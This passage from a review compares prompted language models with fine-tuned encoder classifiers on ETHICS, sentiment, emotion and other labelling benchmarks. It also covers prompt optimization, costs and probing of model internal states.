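A bias towards "False" explains some of the errors. With the plain question, the models recognised 94.0% of the clearly different pairs but only 55.8% of the matching ones. If a single model had those rates, its d′ would be about 1.7, and moving the threshold would raise its accuracy from 74.9% to about 80%. Listing the meanings raises d′ to about 1.9, so the list also helped the models tell the two kinds of pair apart, perhaps by showing how fine the distinctions should be or just by giving the models more information about the word.

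Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. Annotators rechecked 140 fine-grained cases in which a model had disagreed with the dataset, and sided with the model in 76. A single annotator handled most of these cases and read the model's explanation before deciding, which may have biased the decisions toward the model.

The result is similar when a model has to pick the right meaning of one word from a list. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which GPT-4o scored 83.2 and a specially trained system scored 83.0. On labels that professional dictionary editors had since corrected, the best prompted models of 2026 reached about 95%, and a new trained encoder with 298 million parameters reached 90.5%. When the researchers had language models correct the training labels of three older systems and changed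 nothing else, the systems' scores rose by several points.

### The five tasks in ETHICS

ETHICS gives a broader comparison, with more than 130,000 cases in five tasks. Besides the commonsense judgements described earlier, it has these four:

- In the justice task, the model judges whether a reason for treating someone differently, or for claiming to deserve something, is reasonable.
- In the deontology task, which concerns duties, it judges whether an excuse or a supposed responsibility is reasonable. "But the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a good reply to a request to walk the dog, and "But the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not.
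- In the virtue task, it judges whether a person in a short scene shows a given trait, such as honesty or rudeness.
- In the utilitarianism task, it ranks two situations by how pleasant they are for the person in them.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on 13,738 to 28,245 cases per task. For most tasks, GPT-3 instead got 32 examples in its prompt. The long Reddit stories left no room for that many, so those prompts contained eight short descriptions of acts, which were very different from the stories GPT-3 had to judge.

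The utilitarianism task needed a different method because the model had to assess each situation separately. The encoders learned a score U for each situation by minimising −ln σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the situation that people found more pleasant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is small when U ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. GPT-3 instead rated each situation from 1 to 10, after a prompt with five examples whose ratings the researchers had made up.

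The table gives percentages on the ordinary test set and, after the slash, on a harder one.

| Task | Random guessing | Word averaging | GPT-3, prompted | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 / 6.3 | 10.3 / 6.6 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 26.0 / 7.6 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 / 6.3 | 18.2 / 9.7 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 38.8 / 10.3 | 44.2 / 13.6 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
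| Virtue | 8.2 / 8.2 | 8.5 / 8.1 | 18.2 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 8.6 | 40.6 / 13.5 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 / 50.0 | 67.9 / 42.6 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 73.4 / 44.9 | 74.6 / 49.1 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 / 50.0 | 62.9 / 44.0 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 86.5 / 48.7 | 88.5 / 51.1 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 |
| Average | 24.2 / 24.2 | 33.5 / 22.2 | 39.3 / 32.3 | 51.6 / 24.0 | 56.1 / 27.7 | 68.0 / 44.1 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

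GPT-3 averaged 39.3% on the ordinary test set, compared with 71.0% for the best encoder. Relative to the encoders, it did best on utilitarianism, where it matched BERT-base without using any labels from the dataset.

The comparison slightly favours the encoders because, for most tasks, the team tried eight combinations of training settings and used the ordinary test set to choose which run to report for each encoder. On the 3,885 commonsense test cases, picking the highest-scoring of eight equally good runs would add less than one percentage point, far too little to explain a 17-point gap.

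### Scoring by groups

The percentages for justice, deontology and virtue are low partly because a model gets credit only if it judges every case in a group of related cases correctly. Justice and deontology groups have four cases each, so random guessing gets a whole group right 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time. A virtue group has five traits, one of which fits the scene, so a model that randomly guesses "yes" a fifth of the time gets all five right 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 8.2% of the time.

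If a model's errors are independent and equally likely on every case, its accuracy per case is the fourth root of its score for groups of four. GPT-3's 15.2% on justice then becomes about 62%, and RoBERTa's 56.7% becomes about 87%. Converting all three grouped tasks this way gives averages of roughly 69% for GPT-3 and 87% for ALBERT. This reduces the gap between them from 32 points to 18, which is still large.

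The 62% estimate assumes that GPT-3's answers within a group are independent, which may not be true. Each justice group mixes reasonable and unreasonable statements, so a bias towards one answer sharply lowers group scores. A model that always answers "reasonable" gets half the cases right but no complete groups. If GPT-3 had such a bias, its true accuracy per case may have been above 62%. But if some groups are easier than others, correct answers cluster together, and the true figure could be lower.

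The later paper *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) reported both kinds of score, so its results can be used to check the assumption that errors within a group are independent. GPT-4 judged 96% of individual justice statements and 86% of groups correctly, close to the 0.96⁴ ≈ 85% of groups that independence predicts. On deontology, it judged 92.5% of cases and 76% of groups correctly, compared with a prediction of 73% of groups. The assumption worked well for GPT-4, but it could be less accurate for a model with a stronger bias.

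### Why GPT-3 led on the hard test set

On the harder commonsense cases the order reversed. GPT-3 scored 66.0%, and RoBERTa, the best encoder on those cases, scored 63.4%. RoBERTa's score was 27 points lower than on the ordinary test set, while GPT-3's was only 7 points lower.

The way Hendrycks and colleagues chose these cases explains much of the reversal. They trained DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, smaller models built to imitate BERT and RoBERTa, on 80% of the candidate cases and measured the loss on the other 20%. They repeated this five times with different splits, and the cases with the highest average loss became the hard test set. They didn't use GPT-3 in the selection, so the set contains cases that were difficult for models closely related to the ones GPT-3 was compared with.

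Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much such filtering distorts a comparison by running a similar procedure on four datasets with 18 pretrained models. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used that same model. Filtering with stronger models also left more cases on which annotators had disagreed, in the two datasets with the records to check this. ETHICS may share this second problem, because all its cases passed a first agreement check but only the ordinary test set went through another.

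Similarity to the filter cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because ALBERT was not involved in the filter and still fell from 85.1% to 59.0%. The word-averaging baseline, which is unrelated to BERT, fell to 44.0%, worse than guessing. So in many of the hard cases, the words that usually signal one label in the training data appear with the other. This hurts any model that learned those signals from thousands of labels, whereas GPT-3 had seen at most 32.

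The hard set is decent evidence that the encoders' 90% scores depended partly on shortcuts, but it doesn't show much about whether GPT-3 was better at moral judgement, since a filter built on GPT-3's errors could well have produced the opposite ranking. GPT-3's lead was also small, at 2.6 points with a margin of error of about 2, and RoBERTa stayed well ahead on justice, deontology and virtue.

### GPT-4 and later models on ETHICS

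Three years later GPT-4 far outscored the 2020 encoders on most of the hard test set. Rodionov and colleagues tested it on 100 items each for justice, virtue and utilitarianism and 50 each for the rest. They had the model explain its reasoning before answering, and asked it what "a normal (American) person" would think. They write that stating this context improved the results, but give no score without it. The gain is plausible because the labels came from workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues had workers in India relabel the short commonsense cases, the majority answers agreed with the dataset 93.9% of the time.

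For justice they also varied the examples in the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Justice groups correct |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 3 chosen at random | 70% |
| 3 most similar to the new case | 69% |
| 50 chosen at random | 77% |
| 50 most similar to the new case | 86% |

With 100 groups, each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the gain from zero to 50 similar examples is more certain than the steps in between. As in the study of software requirements, picking similar examples relies on a large pool of labelled examples.

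ALBERT scored 38.2% on the hard justice cases and 59.9% on the ordinary ones. GPT-4 beat both scores, so the filtering does not account for its lead. The commonsense result is less clear, because GPT-4's 86% on hard cases is well above RoBERTa's 63.4% on those cases but below its 90.4% on ordinary ones. GPT-4 had easier versions of the virtue and utilitarianism tasks. For virtue, it picked one trait from five, where guessing gives 20%, and for utilitarianism, it compared two situations side by side.

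The wording of the commonsense question made a large difference to GPT-4's accuracy. It was right on 95% of the short acts when asked whether they were acceptable, and on 78% when asked whether the narrator did the right thing. On the long stories it scored 60% when the prompt used Reddit's question, whether the author was an "asshole", and 78% with "right" or "wrong". The researchers tried the second wording because the first had done badly. In their main comparison they reported the better score for each type of story, which inflates the result somewhat. ETHICS had also been public since 2020, and the researchers could only assume that GPT-4 had not trained on it.

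Encoders improved over the same period. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports that a newer encoder, DeBERTa, beat BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on every ETHICS task it was trained for except utilitarianism. DeBERTa scored 59.4% on the hard deontology groups, compared with 37.2% for ALBERT and 76% for GPT-4.

Strong models still get low scores under group scoring, which gives credit only when every answer in a group is correct. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS with about 78,000 cases. Given eight examples per prompt, GPT-4o scored 94.3% on commonsense and 44.5% on virtue, where each group has five traits. If its errors were independent, it judged about 85% of individual traits correctly.

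A model can score near 50% by giving the same answer to every question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a model without examples in the prompt, adding vectors of varying strength to its internal states. Accuracy on commonsense questions ranged from 58.6% to 71.8%, but accuracy on justice stayed at 50.1% and on deontology at 49.7% throughout. Random guessing would have made these scores vary, so the model most likely gave one answer to every justice question and one answer to every deontology question.

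*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four smaller open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four of the ETHICS tasks, scoring each case separately. Fine-tuning on human labels still beat prompting, including prompts with many examples. The models also found their own labels, using the search for mutually predictable answers described earlier. On commonsense cases, this raised Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 86% and Mistral-7B from 67% to 96% without human labels. Llama-3.1-8B improved much less on utilitarianism, from 52% to 60%.

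## How large the gap is now, and what closes it

GPT-4 beat the 2020 encoders on most of ETHICS, but small trained models were still clearly ahead on ordinary research tasks in 2024. *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared five fine-tuned encoders (125 to 435 million parameters) with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The prompts described the dataset and the categories but contained no labelled examples, so all the prompted scores are zero-shot. The table shows accuracy on the paper's three yes/no tasks.

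| Task | Always giving the more common label | GPT-4, zero-shot | Claude 3 Opus, zero-shot | Best fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a news text about the US economy positive? | 73% | 87% | 86% | 92% |
| Does a tweet support Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court? | 50% | 58% | 61% | 94% |
| Does a German political text express anger? | 71% | 20% | 15% | 89% |

The encoders also did better on a fourth task, which had more than two categories. They needed few labelled training examples compared with ETHICS, with under 1,200 for the economy task.

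The anger scores are suspect. The prompted models scored lower than they would have by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer was always "anger", which would have been right 29% of the time. If every reply was a yes or a no, reversing the replies would raise Claude 3 Opus to 85% and GPT-4 to 80%. Models that could not recognise anger would not be wrong so consistently. An error in the label codes or in how the replies were read is more likely, so these scores are weak evidence of the real gap.

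The gap on the Kavanaugh tweets is harder to dismiss. In earlier work on the same tweets, a classifier that used only word counts did almost as well as BERT. Particular words therefore predict most of the labels, and a model can learn which words matter more easily from a thousand examples than from a description of the task.

### Standard benchmarks with plentiful labels

By 2026, prompted models had caught up with trained classifiers on some tasks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The few-shot prompts contained a fixed set of examples of each label. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

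| Task | Training labels | Best encoder | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, few-shot | Claude, zero-shot | Claude, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| SST-2: is a phrase from a film review positive? | 47,144 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
| AG News: four news topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
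| DBPedia: 14 types of encyclopaedia entry | 560,000 | 99.4 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

On IMDB, both prompted models scored higher with no examples in the prompt than encoders trained on 25,000 labels. On SST-2, few-shot Claude matched BERT. Examples raised both prompted models' scores on SST-2 by 2.6 to 3.5 points, but made almost no difference on IMDB and slightly lowered Claude's scores on the two topic tasks.

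The SST-2 results may overstate the encoders' accuracy. The training, validation and test sets total 67,349 phrases, the size of the benchmark's usual training set, where many phrases come from the same sentence. A random split would put parts of one sentence in both the training and the test data. Both prompted models were also well behind the best ones by the end of 2026, so the remaining gaps of one to three points may have narrowed since.

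### Rare labels and few training cases

Prompting has a larger advantage when labels are scarce. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) used 1,090 sentences that people had given one or more of nine labels (eight emotions and "neutral"). They fine-tuned nine encoders in two ways, either as a single classifier for all nine labels or as nine separate yes/no classifiers. They also prompted ten language models.

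The zero-shot prompts contained the annotators' definitions and rules for telling similar emotions apart. The few-shot prompts below added the examples from the annotation guidelines and up to five labelled sentences per emotion. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so common emotions count for more than in macro-F1.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, one classifier | 0.387 | 0.697 |
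| BERT-base, nine yes/no classifiers | 0.450 | 0.670 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, zero-shot | 0.605 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, few-shot | 0.642 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 0.528 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.2, few-shot | 0.577 | 0.699 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, zero-shot | 0.502 | 0.663 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, few-shot | 0.544 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.321 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 0.389 | 0.485 |

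The two encoders in the table were the best of their kind, and Gemini beat both even without examples. Six of the ten prompted models beat the encoders on macro-F1 when given examples, but RoBERTa matched few-shot Claude and GPT-5.2 on micro-F1.

Rare emotions account for most of the difference. Only 27 of the sentences express anger and 24 express fear, so each training run included about 20 of each. RoBERTa never predicted anger, fear or surprise, and usually labelled sentences expressing them, such as "I hate telegram", as sadness. Its F1 for anger was 0, compared with 0.628 for few-shot Gemini. For joy, which 371 sentences express, RoBERTa scored 0.804 and Gemini 0.827.

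Motger and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 write reviews expressing each emotion, added 100 per label to RoBERTa's training data, and gave rare emotions more weight in the loss. This raised RoBERTa's macro-F1 from 0.387 to 0.591, within about five points of Gemini, and its F1 for anger from 0 to 0.501. They chose this setting from more than two dozen they compared on the same data, so the score is probably a little too high. Still, much of RoBERTa's weakness came from having so few training examples of the rare labels.

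### Variation between datasets

The gap on one dataset is a poor guide to the gap on another. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested zero-shot systems on ten datasets of social-media texts in five languages. The task was to identify which of four emotions each text expressed. Jev, a typed decision model, had an average macro-F1 of 0.708, and GPT-6 Luna, a general language model, averaged 0.706. An encoder fine-tuned on each dataset's own training data averaged 0.717.

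Despite the near-tie, scores on individual datasets differed widely in both directions. On German texts from the BRIGHTER dataset, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.854 and the encoder 0.712. On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments and the largest of the ten datasets, Luna scored 0.563 and the encoder 0.778. From this spread, the researchers estimated that on a new dataset Jev could score anywhere from 22 points below the encoder to 20 points above it.

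The encoder's score also depended on training and test data coming from the same dataset. When Piccolo and colleagues trained it on one of the other nine datasets, its average fell to 0.553, even though the four emotions had the same names. The best substitute was often the same collection in another language, which suggests that the kind of text and the way people labelled it mattered more than the language. Someone with no labels for a new task would therefore usually do better with a zero-shot prompt to a strong model than with a classifier trained on another dataset.

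### A prompt in place of 24 published methods

Šuppa and Kopčan made the broadest comparison. They took 24 papers from major language-processing conferences between 2024 and 2026 and replaced the model that produced each paper's labels, scores or rankings with Jev. The comparison covered 46 English test sets and kept the original test data and measures as far as possible. The questions given to Jev quoted each paper's own label definitions but contained no labelled examples, so these results are all zero-shot.

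They counted Jev as matching a paper's method if it scored higher or no more than half a point lower.

| Test sets | Jev matched or beat the paper's method |
|---|---|
| All | 12 of 46 |
| Two possible labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |
| Method not trained on the paper's labels | 8 of 8 |
| Method trained on the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |

Jev matched the competing method on five of the six two-label tests, probably because none of those five methods had learned from the paper's human labels. Four of the five test sets also came from a single paper, on detecting false answers to factual questions. On the sixth test, LifeTox, the competing method had trained on the paper's labels and scored 96.5 against Jev's 78.4. So in this study, no zero-shot yes/no judgement matched a classifier trained on labels for the same task.

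Even the four matches against trained methods are less impressive than they sound. Two of those methods learned from only a few examples, which their developers called 5-shot and 50-shot training. The other two used all the training data, and Jev tied with one and beat the other by 0.6 points.

Most of the shortfalls were moderate. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score. It also matched or beat the papers' own prompted language models on 22 of the 30 test sets that had one, so it was not an unusually weak example of prompting. Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same questions to decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft. Each ranked the same as Jev against the paper's method and its prompted model on at least 37 of 45 test sets.

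The 12 in 46 is not an estimate for text classification in general, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked the papers by hand, before seeing any results, and chose 15 of the 24 because they looked difficult for a prompt. A fixed ten-shot prompt might also have reduced some of the shortfalls, but they did not test one on the 46 sets.

### What 500 labels add

The researchers next tested how much of the shortfall a small number of labels could remove. They used 13 tasks on which Jev had fallen short, and allowed every method 500 training labels plus the same 376 to 1,000 validation labels for choosing between versions. They measured progress as a share of the gap:

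share closed = (new score − zero-shot score) / (paper's score − zero-shot score)

On LifeTox, for example, the best questions raised Jev's score from 78.4 to 94.1, and the paper's method scored 96.5. The questions closed 15.7 points of the original 18.1-point gap, or about 87%.

They compared four ways to use the labels. Bias correction kept Jev's question the same and adjusted the scores of its answers, as in the earlier threshold examples. With optimized questions, they changed what Jev was asked and used the labels to learn how to interpret its answers. The other two methods trained a model's weights. One fine-tuned a conventional encoder, usually RoBERTa or DeBERTa, and the other used LoRA to train small added matrices in Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters.

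| Task | Jev, zero-shot | Bias correction | Optimized questions | Fine-tuned encoder | LoRA on Qwen | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeTox: is a piece of advice unsafe? | 78.4 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| EZ-STANCE A: is a tweet for, against or neutral towards something? | 60.7 | 62.0 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Implicit Hate: which of six kinds of veiled hate does a post express? | 41.9 | 50.3 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
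| INLI: does a statement follow openly, follow by implication, contradict or neither? | 76.8 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
| TB-Dense: how do two events in a news story relate in time? | 54.3 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 68.6 |
| **Median share of the gap closed, 13 tasks** | 0% | 23% | 72% | 59% | 97% | 100% |

The optimized-question scores for single tasks come from one run of the search, while the median of 72% uses the average of three.

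Moving thresholds was rarely enough to close the gap, so Jev's zero-shot answers usually had other faults besides a preference for some labels. Fine-tuning Qwen with LoRA did best. It beat the encoder with the same 500 labelled cases, apparently because Qwen is larger and was pretrained for longer. The scores don't show whether the training taught Qwen these distinctions or only got it to use ones it had already learned.

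These medians are imprecise. The 95% interval for the optimized questions runs from 41% to 97%. Šuppa and Kopčan also developed their search on eight of the 13 tasks, including the test data, and such repeated use tends to inflate results. The other five tasks are a fairer check because they were selected by a rule after the search was final. Their median was again 72%, with a range from 33% to 106%.

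The researchers tuned the encoder only lightly, so its 59% could be too low. Its training was unstable on TB-Dense, where scores ranged from 23 to 42 depending on the random seed. The researchers ran LoRA only once per task. Three of the 13 tasks are different ratings of the same student essays, but leaving them out changes the medians only slightly, to 22%, 69%, 53% and 96%.

The few scores higher than those of the paper's own method should also be compared cautiously, because all but one come from test sets that the researchers had to rebuild when the original data or inputs were not available. On Implicit Hate, for example, LoRA's 63.5 and the 60.0 for the paper's method come from different samples of posts.

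### Why a wrong answer can still be useful

The search for optimized questions keeps the wording whose answers best predict the label, whether or not those answers are correct, while an ordinary prompt search keeps the wording that produces the most correct answers.

The search begins with the original question and several rewrites by a language model. Jev answers each version for 400 of the labelled cases, and the program records the probability of every option. For each version, the program then fits a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to predict the human label from those numbers. It scores the version by how well the regression predicts cases left out of the fitting.

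After each round, the program shows a language model the four best questions and eight of the cases with the worst predictions. The model proposes 20 new versions, which may ask something quite different or add labelled examples. After four rounds, the program tries combinations of good questions and uses the validation labels to choose which version to keep. On six of the 13 tasks, the version kept in the first run included labelled examples in Jev's prompt, so the results mix zero-shot and few-shot prompting.

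An invented example shows how a wrong answer can help. Suppose Jev is asked whether a post calls for violence. It gives a probability of 0.20 to a post that praises a white supremacist group and 0.02 to a complaint about taxes. Both answers are no. If the labellers put the first post under "Incitement to Violence", Jev's answer to it is wrong. But its probability is ten times as high as for the second post, and the regression can use that difference:

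log-odds of the label = 2 × (log-odds of Jev's answer) + 5.3

Jev's log-odds are −1.39 for the first post and −3.89 for the second. The formula turns them into 2.5 and −2.5, or probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.08, so both posts now get the right label.

With a single yes/no question and a positive weight, the regression cannot improve the ranking. With several questions it can, because it combines different evidence. For example, if a second question is whether the post presents one group as superior, a high score on that question could raise the ranking of a post that scores low on violence. The regression can also give an answer a negative weight, which helps when a question ranks the cases in reverse.

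Much of the search's success comes from this step. Šuppa and Kopčan also ran GEPA, an existing method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that get more answers right. On the eight tasks used to develop the search, two forms of GEPA closed a median of 35% and 40% of the gap, compared with 72% for the optimized questions. When GEPA also added labelled examples and corrected the answers for bias before scoring them, it closed 66%, and the difference from 72% was within the margin of error.

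For TB-Dense, the original question quoted the annotation guidelines at length, including a rule that annotators should choose a specific order of events only if they were 80% confident that the writer intended it, and otherwise choose "vague". The search replaced this with a much shorter question that described each option in one plain sentence and omitted the 80% rule. The new question and a regression of 42 numbers together raised the score from 54.4 to 62.4. Bias correction alone raised the original question's score to 60.0, so most of the improvement came from learning how readily to use each label.

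The questions also worked with models other than Jev. With the regression refitted for each model, the average gain was between 15 and 22 points. Qwen3.8-27B without LoRA closed 65% of the gap between its zero-shot score and the paper's method. A user with access to token probabilities can therefore apply the method to a general language model.

### Are annotation conventions the cause?

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. They attributed 18 to an unstated annotation convention, four to a very large or opaque list of labels, and one to rounded probabilities. The other 11 had a different cause or an unclear one.

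Their main example is "Incitement to Violence", one of the six labels in Implicit Hate. The labellers also used it for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, which the name does not suggest. Of the 900 test posts, 150 had this label, but Jev gave it to 85. Even if all 85 were correct, Jev would have found only 57% of the 150.

In a similar example from LifeTox, someone asks how to read a newspaper article without paying for a subscription, and a reply suggests selecting the text and pasting it into a document. The dataset labels this advice "unsafe" because the label covers socially inappropriate behaviour as well as danger. A model that uses the everyday meaning of "unsafe" could reasonably label the advice safe.

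The count of 18 is largely a matter of judgement. A language model drafted the 34 causes, and one of the researchers checked them and changed seven. They rated only five of the 18 convention cases as high-confidence and three as low, including LifeTox. The other companies' models also fell short on every convention test set they were tried on, but this adds little evidence, since trained methods beat Jev on nearly all the test sets whose labels they had learned from.

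If missing conventions are the problem, writing them into the question should help. In the optimized questions, 65 sentences stated a convention. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised the score by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), with bias correction both before and after the addition. The full optimized questions raised it by 14.4 points. Deleting the sentences from the optimized questions lowered the score by only 1.3 points, which could be chance and was not clearly worse than deleting the same amount of other text.

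The effect varied by task, which the average does not show. On EZ-STANCE A, three sets of convention sentences raised the corrected score by 9.6, 9.2 and 1.6 points. On Implicit Hate, the source of the main example, one set lowered the score by 0.8 points and another raised it by 2.5, but neither change was statistically significant. Deleting the sentences from the optimized questions for Implicit Hate did not hurt performance, and in one case it raised the score by 3.7 points.

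Bias correction, by contrast, closed 46% of the gap on Implicit Hate without any stated rule. This makes sense if the labellers used "Incitement to Violence" more broadly than Jev did, because lowering the threshold for that label would correct much of the difference. The prompted language model in the original paper scored 58.0 on this task, close to the trained method's 60.0 and far above Jev's 41.9. The comparison is uncertain because the test set was rebuilt, but the label names may not have hindered every prompted model as much as they hindered Jev.

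The small gain from stating conventions has several possible explanations. Conventions may matter less than the count of 18 suggests. The sentences stating them may be inaccurate, because a language model wrote them from labelled cases and errors without asking the annotators. The model may also ignore a correct rule, as Mistral-7B did when Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions in their protest codebook. Finally, some conventions, such as how much sarcasm makes a post hateful, may be too detailed to state in a sentence, and labelled examples would then convey them better.

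The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the labels contain useful information missing from the papers' definitions, and that the rules produced by the search included only a small part of it.

### What each method costs

Valdes Gonzalez estimated the cost of labelling a million texts at January 2026 prices. The ranges cover the four benchmarks, whose texts differ in length.

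| Method | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder on a rented server | $5–33 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | $192–843 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | $387–1,903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | $327–1,175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot | $600–2,702 |

The examples in a few-shot prompt are expensive because the user pays for them again with every new text. On IMDB, they raised GPT-4o's cost from $843 to $1,538 per million reviews and its macro-F1 by 0.05 points. Typed decision models have made zero-shot prompting cheaper. Jev's median cost in the 24-paper study was $50 per million items, though those texts were different.

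Encoders are usually faster as well, but this depends on the hardware. Motger and colleagues ran RoBERTa-large on a graphics card at about 1 millisecond per sentence, while Gemini-3.5-Flash took 1.2 seconds. When Valdes Gonzalez ran the encoders on ordinary processors, zero-shot GPT-4o was faster than RoBERTa on the long IMDB reviews, with a median time of 345 milliseconds against 622. Decision models also reduce the delay. OpenAI's took about a fifth as long to answer as GPT-6 Luna, the language model it runs on, and had the same average accuracy in the tests by Piccolo and colleagues.

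These figures exclude the cost of labels. At an assumed ten cents each, the 47,144 training labels for SST-2 would cost about $4,700. BERT costs roughly $590 less per million phrases than few-shot Claude, which had the same score, so it would have to classify about eight million phrases to recover the cost of the labels. For a one-off study of 20,000 texts, prompting would be much cheaper.

The same applies to the methods that used 500 training labels. The search for better questions cost a median of $1.66 and took 11 minutes, while LoRA took about an hour on one high-end graphics card. At ten cents each, the training and validation labels for either method would cost $88 to $150. A user who has paid for those labels has little reason to choose the less accurate method to save on computing costs, although LoRA requires training code and suitable hardware.

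A cheaper option is to use a zero-shot prompt only where the model is confident. Šuppa and Kopčan tried this with Jev on 13 test sets scored by plain accuracy or by whether the top-ranked answer was right. When Jev answered everything, it fell short of the published method on six of them. On three of those six, it usually matched the published accuracy by skipping its least confident answers, and it still labelled between 41% and 87% of the cases. This does not make Jev as good as the published methods, which had to label the difficult cases too, but it leaves fewer cases for a person or a trained classifier. The other three required picking the right cyberattack technique from a list of 737, and no confidence threshold brought Jev up to the published accuracy.

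## What can be read inside a model whose answers are poor

All the comparisons so far judged a model by its answers. Anyone who runs an open model can also record its internal states while it reads a text, and check whether they differ between positive and negative cases. If the states separate the cases but the answers don't, the model encoded the relevant information and the error arose later. Studies from autumn 2026 disagree about the cause. One attributes the error to a misplaced threshold, another to the way the instruction asks for the judgement, and another to cues that push the answer in the wrong direction. A serious objection to the whole approach is that a trained classifier can find information in a model's states that has nothing to do with any judgement the model makes.

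### How researchers train and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's states distinguish wrong acts from harmless ones. They run the model on 1,000 labelled acts, each followed by "Wrong:", and save the state at the last position after one chosen layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe is usually a logistic regression on these numbers:

p = σ(w · h + b)

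Here h is the saved state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the probe's score measures how far a state lies along it. Some researchers find a direction without training, by subtracting the average state of the negative cases from the average state of the positive ones.

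A probe with 4,096 weights trained on 1,000 acts can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. It can therefore be judged only by its score on acts left out of training.

Splitting cases randomly into training and test sets is not enough when the cases are related. Laubrock used human texts together with AI texts on the same topics. If a human text were in the training set and its AI counterpart in the test set, the probe might benefit from recognising the topic. Laubrock therefore split the texts into ten parts and kept each human original in the same part as everything derived from it. Villuri and colleagues, whose test items follow 30 patterns of logical proof, trained on 29 patterns and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each pattern.

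Choosing the layer that does best on the test items can also inflate the score, because a model has several dozen layers and one will do best partly by luck. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only the training patterns. Laubrock reported the layer two thirds of the way up in every model.

Another control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. A sound procedure should then score at chance, and Laubrock's did, with an average AUROC of 0.50. Good scores with shuffled labels would mean that information about the test cases was leaking into training.

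A probe that passes these checks shows that a simple formula can compute the label from the model's states, but not that the model itself computes the label.

Some of these gaps can be found from a model's probabilities, without a probe. Laubrock cites Hu and Levy (2023), who found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that asking a model for a judgement can underestimate what its probabilities show. In the dispute over grammar, for example, the GPT-3 models gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability nearly every time, but did little better than chance when asked whether a sentence was correct.

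### A misplaced threshold

The clearest case of a wrong threshold is the 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logic questions. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single edit. In 527 of 600 cases, that edit reversed the statement, for instance by adding a "not".

The researchers gave the same questions to larger models from the same family, Qwen3:

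| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the more probable of "yes" and "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the log-odds | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
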